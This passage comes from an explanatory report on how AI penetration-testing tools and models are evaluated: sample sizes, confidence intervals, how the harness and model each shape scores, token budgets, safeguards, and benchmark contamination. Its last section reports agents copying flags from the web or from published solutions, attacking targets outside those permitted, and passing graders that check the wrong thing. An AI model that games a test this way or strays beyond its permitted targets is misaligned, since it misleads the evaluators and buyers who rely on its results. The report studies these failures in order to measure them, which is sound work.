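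Runs may take different routes to the same outcome. Erdem counted 98 different "strategies" in GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs, and no two of the 56 successful runs used the same one. But a strategy here means the sequence of stages the model went through, so one extra step is enough to make a new one. The timing of the first successful exploit varied little, with each model's average falling between the fourth and sixth step.

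The percentages are a poor guide to current tools because all four models are small or old and the target was much simpler than a company network. The harness also prompted a model to move on when it repeated itself or stayed too long in one stage, which may have hidden some of the variation. The study is still good evidence that a few runs can give misleading results, and Erdem published all 400 logs, so others can check the counts.

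### What the audit changed

An early draft of the study reported that Claude refused the task in 42% of its runs. Erdem checked the complete logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The errors came back in about half a second, while Claude's real answers took 2 to 5 seconds. In one run, Claude had carried out four steps of the attack before the error arrived. Other Anthropic customers reported the same error on the same dates.

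The harness had recorded these errors under the same label as refusals, which caused the confusion. It also didn't retry them, because it retried only one other kind of provider error. After the correction, Erdem found that no model kept refusing after the harness's single follow-up message, which repeated that the test was authorised. Erdem tried no other wording, so the result doesn't show how often the models would refuse a request without that assurance.

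The correction also leaves two possible success rates for Claude. It succeeded in 61 runs, and provider errors cut short the other 39. Its success rate is 61% if those 39 runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Three of the successful runs also had an error but recovered, and excluding them too still gives 100% (58 out of 58). Excluding the interrupted runs moves Claude from second place, behind Gemini, to first.

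Counting the interrupted runs as failures lowers the rate by 39 points, which is a large bias in an estimate of the model's ability. Erdem argues that the errors make the 61% less precise but don't bias it, because they were unrelated to what the model was doing. That would be true if the interrupted runs were left out of the calculation. The 61% does describe the whole tool as a customer would have experienced it that night, on a busy service and with a harness that didn't retry. Even that figure depended on the hour, since Claude exploited the web shop in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50.

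A tester can avoid the problem by repeating interrupted runs. In the main tests for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which covered subjects other than security, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) repeated a run whenever a single call to a model lasted more than 90 minutes. As with the lost run on Zero Energy, the tester should set the rule in advance and apply it to every model. Reporting both rates and the number of interrupted runs lets readers use the rate that fits their question.

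An audit of the harness's code also showed that Claude had run at the default temperature of 1.0 because the harness sent no temperature to Anthropic. Erdem had meant to set it to 0.3 for all four models. A higher temperature tends to produce more varied runs, so Erdem left Claude out of the comparison of strategies.

The harness also deliberately gave the models different amounts of history. It sent qwen, which ran locally, its entire conversation, but sent the other three only the opening messages and roughly the last five exchanges, to stay within limits on text length. In 57% of its runs, qwen found login details on the file server and tried them on the remote-login service. GPT-4o-mini did the same in 49%, and Claude and Gemini never did. The abstract links this behavior to longer history, but GPT-4o-mini had the same short history as Claude and Gemini. The order of attack is a likelier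 explanation. GPT-4o-mini and qwen usually began with the file server, whereas Claude and Gemini had already attacked the login service before they reached the file server.

### Three successes in ten, and six in ten

Few laboratories can afford 100 runs of a large test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes one such test, The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of around 20 machines. The model starts without login details and has to steal some, move between machines and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

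AISI first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts, chance could account for much of the difference.

A confidence interval shows how much. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If a tool succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the interval is

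(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many experiments, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 3 successes in 10, the middle of the interval is 0.356 and the margin is 0.248 on each side, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10 it runs from about 31% to 83%.

The formula also gives sensible answers at the extremes. A model that fails all ten attempts has an interval from 0% to 28%, so it may well succeed if someone keeps trying. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy give an interval from 76% to 100%.

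Fisher's exact test directly assesses whether two rates differ, which overlapping intervals don't settle. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the older version in 3 of 10. If the versions were equally good, those nine successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts, which gives 167,960 equally likely arrangements. In 62,120 of them, the successes split 6 to 3 or more unevenly. Dividing 62,120 by 167,960 gives a *p*-value of about 0.37, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually want a *p*-value below 0.05. With the older version's result unchanged, the newer version would have needed to succeed in 9 of its 10 attempts to reach that.

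This doesn't show that the versions are equally good, because the test was too small to tell. If their true rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts each would give a *p*-value below 0.05 only about one time in eight.

The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and adds some evidence. Epoch AI reports that the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model succeeded in any of its 10. An exact test that combines the two ranges gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI concluded from a wider set of benchmarks that the newer version was much stronger at developing exploits. It also found that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for the early version.

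### What the number of completed steps adds

Counting the steps a model completes gives more information than recording a pass or a fail, because the count can show progress among models that never finish. The early Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that evaluation, averaged 16.

However, the average of 22 includes three runs that completed all 32 steps. The other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. The early Mythos Preview's lead therefore came largely from the three complete runs. This could happen if one or two difficult steps stop most runs and the rest of the attack is easier.

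A run that gets stuck at step 18 also misses every step that depends on it, so ten runs of 32 steps don't give 320 separate observations. To compare two models properly, a reader needs the step count for each run, not just the average, and could then test whether one model's runs tend to rank above the other's. The newer version's six complete runs guarantee it an average of at least 19 steps. That minimum is lower than the early version's average of 22, although the newer version's real average was presumably higher.

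AISI's chart of progress on the range shades the area between each model's best and worst runs. This area is not a confidence interval, though readers may mistake it for one. Extra runs can widen it but never narrow it, whereas they usually narrow a confidence interval. For three older models, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so a bend in the line at 10 million tokens could come from the change in sample.

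### Two counts for GPT-5.5

Published reports disagree about GPT-5.5's success rate on The Last Ones. The Decoder's article on AISI's first evaluation of the model gives 2 successes in 10, while AISI's later post gives 3 in 10 and doesn't mention the earlier figure. Both numbers may be correct for different sets of runs. AISI may also have tested a different version of the model, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the chart in the later post as showing "GPT-5.5-Cyber", though AISI's own text says only GPT-5.5. A larger token budget is unlikely to explain the difference, because OpenAI reports that AISI's first tests already allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

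The reason for the change is unconfirmed, but it shouldn't affect conclusions about the model. The interval for 2 successes in 10 runs is about 6% to 51%, and almost all of it lies inside the interval for 3 in 10. Ranking GPT-5.5 against another model on the basis of that one extra success would mean relying on noise. If laboratories published the date, model version and outcome of every run, readers could at least tell a correction from a new experiment.

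### Success once and success every time

The gap between capability (succeeding at least once) and reliability (succeeding every time) widens with the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chances over ten are:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 0 |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |

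Published benchmarks count success over different numbers of attempts. AISI's ranges, Cybench and CyberGym report success in a single attempt, according to Epoch AI's list. OpenAI counts one of its own cyber ranges as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, and its capture-the-flag score allows 12. Anthropic's test on smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money, allows 8. A model that solves a range in one attempt out of ten has an 81% chance of passing under the 16-attempt rule, so a score under that rule can't be compared with one from AISI.

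"One attempt" can mean different things. In McFadyen and colleagues' main tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the tests it received feedback on whether each answer was correct. A tool allowed only one answer would face a harder task.

The calculation also fails if attempts aren't independent. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts across ten networks because it always breaks into three of them and never into the other seven, it would still compromise only three after ten attempts at each. The early Mythos Preview sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on one range, which shows that repeated attempts help there, but not that they would help against a company whose network has no weakness the model can find.

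If an attacker can retry, what matters is the chance of at least one success in the number of attempts they can make before someone notices. AISI's ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so we can't estimate that number from them.

A buyer who commissions one test needs the rate for a single attempt, because a tool with a 30% rate would miss a route into the network seven times out of ten and produce a reassuring report each time it did. The buyer can improve the odds by running the tool several times and combining the findings. Erdem suggests that GPT-4o-mini's varied routes could be an advantage here. Safety limits, however, have to hold on every run. A tool that stays within its permitted targets in 99% of runs has a 63% chance of straying at least once in 100 runs.

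A regulator has to consider both figures, because a developer could otherwise quote whichever suited it. When deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, the regulator should look at the chance of at least one success and allow for uncertainty in the success rate. For the early Mythos Preview, the interval of 11% to 60% per attempt gives a chance of at least one success in ten attempts of between 68% and nearly 100%. When deciding whether to accept a tool or safeguard that has to work reliably, the regulator should look at the chance of success every time.

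### How many runs are enough, and what they cost

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the difference a tester wants to detect. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of a *p*-value below 0.05, using a standard approximation. Fisher's exact test needs a few more runs.

| True success rates of the two tools | Runs needed for each tool |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
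| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

Ten runs are enough to tell a poor tool from a very good one, but not to rank two similar tools. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, and closer to 100 to detect medium-sized differences. Thirty runs are enough to distinguish a rate of 75% from one of 35%, but Erdem's other example, 50% against 19%, needs about 36. With 30 runs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

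This is affordable on a small target. Erdem cites a cost of $0.30 to $0.60 per run for a comparable tool, so 100 runs would cost $30 to $60. Collecting 100 runs one after another took 5.5 to 21 hours, depending on the model.

Large ranges cost far more. On Zero Energy, 42 runs each of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra would cost about $25,000 at their median costs. The GPT-6.2 Astra runs alone would take nearly four weeks on a single copy of the network. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would cost about $130,000 even if both models were as cheap as GPT-6.2 Astra. A government or a large AI company could pay that for an important decision, but few universities or buyers could.

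Testers can save money by stopping early when the answer is clear, provided they set the stopping rule before they start. Someone who checks the *p*-value after every run and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will find many differences that don't exist.

It may also be better to spend the money on more targets. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would measure a model's success rate there very precisely but reveal little about how it would do on other networks. When AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, it accounts for the choice of tasks by recalculating the result 1,000 times with randomly redrawn sets of tasks and runs. The estimates for the newest models are still very uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Running those six again would not help much, since the newer models already complete nearly all of them every time.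 AISI would need more long tasks, and each takes experts many hours to build and time.

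## Separating the tool from the model inside it

More runs make a success rate more precise, but they don't show how much of it is due to the tool's own design. A company that sells an attack tool may write its own harness and rent the model from an AI developer. If the tool's success rate rises from 40% to 60% in a month, the company may have improved its harness or only switched to a newer model. Competitors could make the same switch the next day, so a buyer has good reason to ask which happened.

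A score depends on at least six things:

score = *f*(model, harness, security programs, budget, safeguards, target)

The model means an exact version and its settings, such as temperature. The budget covers tokens, time and the number of attempts. Safeguards are the provider's measures for blocking dangerous requests. The target includes any hints or login details the tester supplies. Because results vary from run to run, the score is an average over many runs.

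To credit a difference in score to one of the six, a tester has to change that one and keep the other five the same. This is harder than it sounds, because a change to one often brings a change to another:

| What the tester wants to measure | What may change with it |
|---|---|
| Model | The harness may treat models differently, as Erdem's did when it shortened the history for three models out of four |
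| Harness | A harness with several agents may use more tokens |
| Security programs | The harness may need new instructions for a new program |
| Budget | In longer runs, the harness may start to replace old text with summaries |
| Safeguards | The provider may offer unfiltered access only to a different version of the model |
| Target | A new set of targets may come with more hints |

The budget can change how much the harness affects the result. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the harness summarised earlier text once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. Short runs never reached that point, but the success of long runs depended partly on how good the summaries were.

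### Two tools and two models

In this invented example, two tools attack the same targets with the same budget, first with an old model and then with a new one:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 20% | 70% |
| Tool Y | 40% | 60% |

Y leads by 20 points with the old model, and X leads by 10 with the new one. This could happen if Y's harness gives the model detailed instructions for every step. The instructions help a weak model that couldn't plan the steps itself, but they stop a strong model from trying a better approach.

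Which tool is better depends on the model used. Y has the higher average, at 50% against 45%, but the averages would change if the tester added a third model. X is "10 points better" only for someone who will use the new model.

It is also unclear how much credit the model deserves. Suppose a company moves from tool Y with an old model to tool X with a new one, and its success rate rises from 40% to 70%. If it changes the model first, the new model adds 20 percentage points and X then adds 10. If it changes the tool first, the success rate falls by 20 points, and the new model then adds 50. Both accounts are correct, and averaging them gives the model 35 points and the tool −5. But a company that will only use the new model would be wrong to conclude that X makes its results worse, because X adds 10 points with that model.

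The difficulty is that the tools and models interact. X gains 50 points from the new model and Y gains 20, so the interaction is 30 points. If it were zero, the gap between the tools would be the same with both models, and the order of the company's changes wouldn't matter.

### What a full grid costs

A tester can look for interactions by trying every tool with every model. Five tools and six models make 30 combinations, so running each of 40 tasks ten times per combination takes 12,000 runs. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run cost about $10 when the limit was 50 million tokens. At that price, the 12,000 runs would cost around $120,000.

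McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks, none of them about security. They ran each model five times on each of the 398 tasks under each of two feedback rules, for a total of 23,880 runs. All the runs used the same harness, so the results support comparisons between models in that harness but can't show whether the models would rank the same way in another. Repeating the runs in four more harnesses would have brought the total to almost 120,000.

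The tester could run a partial grid of 10 combinations instead of all 30 by trying one tool with all six models and one model with all five tools. The tester would then have to estimate the other 20 scores, usually by assuming that the effects of tool and model add up. This assumption can be wrong. In the invented example, if the tester had run X with both models and Y only with the old one, X's gain of 50 points from the new model would imply that Y rises from 40% to 90%, but Y's real score with the new model is 60%.

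A tester can check the assumption by running a few extra combinations, preferably ones that a buyer is likely to use. To detect an interaction as reliably as an equally large difference between two tools, the tester needs about twice as many runs of each combination, because the estimate combines four uncertain success rates instead of two.

Some combinations are impossible, such as the current version of PentestGPT with one of OpenAI's models.

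### How testing software changes a score

Even a test without an attack tool has software around the model, and that software can matter more than the model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) used ten models to audit eight sets of security questions, 48,662 questions in total. Some asked for facts, while others asked the model to rate a vulnerability or name the group behind an attack.

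The researchers describe a benchmark as a series of stages, each of which works on the output of the one before. For a model *m*, the score is

*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

The formula works from the inside out. *D* is the dataset of questions and correct answers, and *P* turns each question into a prompt. *I* is inference, in which the model produces a response under settings such as a length limit. *E* extracts an answer from the response and marks it, and *A* combines the marks into a score. A change at any stage can change *S* even if *m* stays the same.

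One failure in a benchmark called SecEval went through the stages like this:

1. The dataset supplied a question with options labeled A to D.
2. The prompt asked for the letters of the correct options and nothing else.
3. The test's script limited the response to five tokens, enough for a few letters. But the researchers reached GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejected any limit below 16. Azure returned an error message, and GPT-5.4 never answered the question.
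4. The script stored the error message as GPT-5.4's response and searched it for the letters A to D. Occasionally it found the right one by accident.
5. The script averaged the marks for all 2,189 questions and reported a score of 0.3%.

When the researchers raised the limit to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. The first score was the result of an incompatibility between the script's token limit and the web service, which made every response an error message. Reading a few stored responses or counting the invalid ones would have revealed the problem.

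Berriche and colleagues found 15 such failure modes, and every benchmark had at least two. The largest gap at the inference stage was 85.9 points, for the model Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench, but the researchers made three changes at once to recover those points. They removed a rule that stopped the model at its first line break, gave it room to finish reasoning, and ignored the reasoning when they looked for the answer. The SecEval case is therefore better evidence of the effect of a single setting.

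Failures can also raise a score. In one task, only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses contained an answer that the scoring script could read, and both were correct. The script left out the other 998 and reported 100%. Counting them as wrong gives a score of 0.2%.

The researchers then ran all ten models in a common harness that standardised nine settings wherever the benchmarks allowed. All but GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On a set of 100 computer security questions, all four models specialised for security fell three to seven places, while Gemma-4, a general model, rose six. A company that had picked a specialised model for its rank in the original test might have made a poor choice.

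The new rankings also depend on choices about scoring. The common harness uses a language model to judge what each response means, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets full marks. That is sensible for a test of knowledge, but a product that passes a model's output directly to another program may need the exact format. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are defensible. They checked that the changes in rank didn't depend on which questions were in each set, but they didn't measure how much the scores would vary if they ran the models again.

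These numbers don't transfer directly to agents, because the audit covered only question-and-answer tests. An agent that mistypes a command can read the error and try again, so a formatting mistake may do less harm. But an attack may take hundreds of calls to the model, and a fault in any one of them can end the run. Similar failures do occur in tests of agents. Erdem's harness, for example, recorded a provider's error messages as refusals. An agent's harness also has more settings to report, and even for the simpler question sets, Berriche and colleagues couldn't reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone.

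### Changing parts of the harness

Several penetration-testing agents built on the same model can show what the harness contributes. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, a study from Virginia Tech, tested three that all used GPT-4: PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal. Each divides the work between components, such as a planner and a part that writes commands. The researchers tried them on practice machines with between 8 and 22 subtasks each and measured the share of subtasks completed. They then added five features to each agent, one at a time:

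| Added feature | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory of earlier results | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Structured messages between components | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Checks before using a program | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Changing the plan after a failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Monitoring the network in real time | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

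The ability to change plans more than doubled AutoAttacker's completion rate, to 53.0%, level with the unmodified PenHeal. PentestGPT gained less from that ability than from better messages between its components. So the value of a part depends on the rest of the harness as well as on the model. Huang and colleagues had already rated PenHeal's planning as "high", but PenHeal still gained most from improvements to planning, so a buyer who relied on that rating would have underestimated the room for improvement.

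The study is weaker evidence on how the features work together. Its maximum of 100% for each agent is exactly the agent's original rate plus the five separate gains, so it looks like a calculated sum rather than an experimental result. If shared memory and structured messages both prevent the same repeated scan, an agent with both benefits only once, and the true total is lower than the sum.

It is also hard to tell whether the three harnesses improve on GPT-4 used as an ordinary chat assistant. Huang and colleagues give GPT-4 a completion rate of 72.7%, well above all three harnesses, but this is the average of its rates in seven task categories. The same calculation gives 46% for AutoAttacker, 69% for PentestGPT and 73% for PenHeal, which doesn't match the starting rates in the table. PenHeal is far worse than GPT-4 alone if we use the table's rates, but about equal if we use the category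 averages.

The researchers rebuilt AutoAttacker and PenHeal from published descriptions, so the originals might have done better or worse. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may already keep track of their results and change failing plans without help, in which case the same features would add less today.

### Published scores on XBOW's web challenges

Vendors often publish scores on the same public test, which seems to make their products easy to compare. One popular test is a set of 104 web security challenges, each a small web application with a hidden flag. Waisman (2024) announced in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that the security company XBOW was releasing the challenges so that others could test their own products.

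Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN* advertises a perfect score. The scores for another tool, Shannon, come from *XBOW Analysis*, in the documentation for a third tool, pwnkit. All the figures are claims by companies or developers with products to promote.

| Tool | Claimed result | Source code supplied | XBOW's descriptions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, according to pwnkit | 96.15%, or 100 of 104 | Yes | Yes |
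| Penetrify, standard and deep modes | 104 of 104 | No | No |
| Penetrify, fast mode | 103 of 104 | No | No |

Giving an agent the source code can change what a challenge tests. According to pwnkit's documentation, its agent failed one challenge on every attempt with every model when it could only use the running application. With the source code, the agent solved it in 12 turns using GPT-5.4, because the application's login details were written in the code. The developers also say that KinoSec and MAPTA, like Shannon, used the short description XBOW supplies with each challenge, and that adding these descriptions helped pwnkit on some challenges.

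If all these claims are accurate, Penetrify solved more challenges with less help, but its harness may not be the reason. Penetrify's headline figures include an average solving time of about 13 minutes in fast mode and prices from $37.50 per scan, but no model or token budget. A tool with a stronger model, or ten times as many tokens, could solve more challenges even with a worse harness. The gap is also small. The two tools differ on four challenges, all in Penetrify's favor, and if each challenge were equally likely to favor either tool, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

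A fair comparison of the harnesses would give both tools the same model, budget and access to each application. A buyer who only wants to check Penetrify's claim could buy a scan of every challenge, which would cost $3,900 at the lowest advertised price. Vendors could also keep the full record of each success. The developers of pwnkit withdrew one of their claimed solutions until they had reproducible evidence.

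### Token budgets

The effect of the budget is easier to measure, because a tester can keep the same tool and target and let the runs continue longer. AISI has done this for cyber tasks and found large effects.

To estimate progress over time, AISI runs each model in a simple harness with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It measures the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. AISI accepts that the limit makes models look less capable than they are, but without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

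AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the 2.5 million token limit with a limit of 50 million. With the larger budget, the estimated horizon of the most capable models rises from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend for models released over the previous year also becomes about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. Giving every model the same budget can therefore still hide part of the difference between them.

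Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on the task. A tester could use 50 million tokens for one long attempt or for five attempts of 10 million each. The five short attempts would probably all fail on The Last Ones, but they might do better than the single long attempt on a set of quick puzzles.

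Additional tokens bring diminishing returns. In its work with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds 4 points, the next 4 points take another 20 million. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

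Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This invented example shows how it can fall and then rise:

| Token limit | Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 5% | $20 |
| 10 million | $4 | 30% | $13 |
| 50 million | $10 | 40% | $25 |

A company that tests many simple applications might choose the 10 million limit. A government that wants to know what a determined attacker could do should care more about the 40%, since such an attacker might be willing to pay $25.

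Two tools can be given equal budgets in tokens or in dollars. With 10 million tokens each, the tool with the more expensive model costs more to run, while with $10 each, the tool with the cheaper model gets more attempts or longer ones. The safest course is to publish success rates at several budgets, with both token counts and dollar costs, so readers can see whether one tool leads throughout or only above a certain budget.

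AISI's results only partly separate the model from the harness. The models needed a harness that could condense their earlier work in order to use 50 million tokens, so a tool that condenses its history badly might gain nothing from the extra tokens. AISI says it cannot measure precisely how much the harness and the model each contributed, but comparisons of models in the same type of harness suggest that some models can use large token budgets better than others.

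### Hosted models that change or disappear

A model's name may not identify which version was tested. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had two versions. AISI warns that large gains in capability don't always come with a new release. McFadyen and colleagues state which version they tested, and readers need that detail to match their results to AISI's earlier ones.

When a vendor rents the model in its product, a new model version can change the product's score without any work by the vendor. If tool X in the invented example switched from the old model to the new one, its success rate would rise from 20% to 70% with the same harness. An update can also lower the score, because a harness that depends on specific model behavior, such as how the model formats commands, may stop working properly. A tool may therefore pass the test for a maturity level with one version of its model and fail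 it with the next.

Berriche and colleagues recommend that testers who use a hosted model report its exact identifier and the time of the run. Readers can then spot a change of model, but once the provider retires a model, no one outside the company can repeat the test. Suppose Y's maker published Y's 40% result with the old model, and the provider withdrew that model before anyone had tested X with it. Readers could then only compare X's 70% with the new model to Y's 40% with the old one. X would appear to be 30 points better, although the gap with the same model is 10.

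Testers can prevent this by running every tool with both models before the old one disappears. They can also include a model with openly available weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and keep a copy to run on their own computers. Berriche and colleagues did this for eight of their ten models and recorded the exact version of each. But an open model may be weaker than the hosted one that customers use, and as the two-by-two example shows, the harness that works better with a weak model may work worse with a strong one.

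### Safeguards on or off

If a provider's safeguards block a request, the run may fail even though the model could have completed the attack. Berriche and colleagues switched off the content filters for both hosted models so that questions wouldn't fail just for being about security. Their scores therefore apply to the models without those filters, and a customer using the default settings might get lower scores.

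Testing a model with its safeguards off gives a better estimate of what it can do. An AI developer needs to know this before release, since an attacker may find a way around the safeguards or steal the model. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from it. If one laboratory tests without safeguards and another tests with them, a higher score for the first does not show that its model is more capable.

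Safeguards can also change which of two tools scores higher. Even if both tools have permission to attack the target, one harness may word its requests in a way that triggers the filter more often. Suppose tool A succeeds in 70% of runs without safeguards and 30% with them, while tool B succeeds in 60% and 55%. A is the better choice for a customer whose provider allows unfiltered access, and B is better for everyone else. Testers should count blocked requests separately from failed attacks, because a vendor may be able to prevent the blocks by arranging different access with the provider.

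### The product as sold, or its parts

Evaluators differ in what they test. Some test the whole product with the settings a customer would receive. Others vary one part at a time, running one model in several harnesses or several models in one harness.

Buyers have a strong reason to test the whole product. A hospital that buys a penetration-testing tool will use its harness and model together, and doesn't need to know which of them accounts for the results. The parts may also interact so strongly that results for each alone would be misleading. Some products can't be taken apart, because the vendor won't let customers change the model or because the product uses different models for different jobs.

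A result for the whole product applies only to one combination of model and harness, and vendors can change the model at any time. It also does little to help a government judge whether a new model is dangerous, because an attacker can put the model in a different harness. Developers need to test the parts separately too, because they can't tell from an overall success rate of 50% whether to improve the planner, pay for a better model or raise the token limit.

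An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both approaches by testing the product as sold and then running the same model in a simple public harness, such as Cochise, with the same programs, budget, safeguards and targets. If the product succeeds in 70% of runs and the simple harness in 66%, the vendor's harness adds about 4 percentage points. The product may still be worth buying for its reports and safety controls, but not for its attack performance. If the simple harness succeeds in only 30% of runs, the vendor's harness adds much more, about 40 points.

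The simple harness will suit some models better than others, but it is public, so anyone can inspect it and keep using the same version. When the vendor adopts a new model, the evaluator can repeat both tests. If the new model then does better in the simple harness than in the product, the vendor's instructions are probably now hindering it, as Y's might hinder a stronger model.

An evaluator can run this extra test only if the vendor names its model. If the vendor refuses, the evaluator can still test the product as sold, but should publish the run dates with the score and treat any later version as untested.

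## Scores gained by leaked answers, shortcuts and faulty grading

Whichever model it uses, a tool can score well without doing the work that the test's designers had in mind. There are four main ways this can happen:

| How the tool gets the score | Example | Would new, unpublished tasks prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| It remembers the answer from training | The model's training data included a published solution | Yes |
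| It finds the answer online during the test | The tool searches the web and copies the flag | Yes |
| It breaks the test's rules | The tool attacks a machine outside the permitted targets | No |
| It satisfies a grader that checks the wrong thing | The grader accepts a crashed server as a successful exploit | No |

Contamination usually means that the training data contained the test's tasks or answers. NIST uses "solution contamination" more broadly, to include answers that a model finds online during the test, so a reader comparing contamination rates needs to check which meaning applies.

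### Old tasks and live competitions

Players often publish their solutions after a capture-the-flag contest, and benchmarks built from old contests reuse the same tasks. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, taken from contests held between 2017 and 2023, with tasks from five contests that were still running in July and August 2025. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses, with up to three attempts per task and about $3 per attempt.

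The CTFusion software enters all the tools in a live contest as a single team. It tracks each tool's progress separately, so one tool's success doesn't help another. It sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each task, which limits the effect on the human contestants' rankings.

The tools solved an average of 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations of model and harness did better on the old tasks, and the three models ranked in the same order on both sets. These models are well behind current ones, so the gap is more informative than the rates.

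Difficulty may explain part of the gap. The website CTFtime weights each contest by participation, results and votes, and the weight is a rough guide to difficulty. The average was 31.6 for the NYU contests and 39.6 for the live ones, so the live tasks were probably somewhat harder. But two of the live contests, with weights of 55 and 69, account for the higher average, and the other three had weights of about 25, below the NYU average. Comparing those three with NYU contests of similar weight would be a fairer test. Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

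Lee and colleagues also told the tool not to use prior knowledge of the task. With two of the models, its total fell from 49 solves in 360 to 35. They attribute much of this drop to contamination, but the evidence is weak. A simple comparison of the two totals gives a *p*-value slightly above 0.1. The instruction may also have reduced the models' use of ordinary security knowledge, and a model may not be able to ignore what it has memorized.

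The evidence on web search is stronger. When Lee and colleagues added a search function to one of the harnesses, its solves on the NYU tasks rose from 68 (12.59%) to 130 (24.07%) across 180 tasks and three models. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The tool copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other 8. Those cases could account for all 62 extra solves, although the tool might have solved some of the tasks anyway.

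The harness required the tool to begin every task with a web search, so the result doesn't show how often a tool would look up answers without being instructed to. Human contestants search the web too, but during a live contest they can find only general techniques, because nobody has published the answers yet.

### Where each flag came from

A gap between two averages can't show which individual solves were genuine. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, an August study, looked for the answer in the execution record, which lists a tool's commands and their results. Their method has four steps:

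1. Put the tool's actions in order and label each with its stage of the attack and the technique used.
2. Find the first action that really exploits the target.
3. Find where the flag first appears: in output from the target, in an outside source, or only in the model's own reasoning.
4. Count the solve as an executed attack if the flag came from the target after the exploit.

Language models from two companies did the judging separately, and people reviewed all 127 flags that had appeared only in a model's reasoning. The study covered 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from four benchmarks. The models recovered 1,056 flags. In this table, the first count is calculated from the study's other figures:

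| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack visible in the record | 770 | 72.9% |
| Reasoning that a person confirmed as a real solution | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed in the test environment, with no attack needed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked during the run, guessed, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The task's designers had therefore left most of the unearned flags within easy reach. A tool that reads such a flag may not have broken any rule, but its success is weak evidence that it can attack.

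If only executed attacks count, each model's score falls by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. That rule is too strict for some tasks because a model can legitimately solve a cryptography puzzle by reasoning alone. Also counting solutions confirmed to come from reasoning would reduce the average drop to about 12 points.

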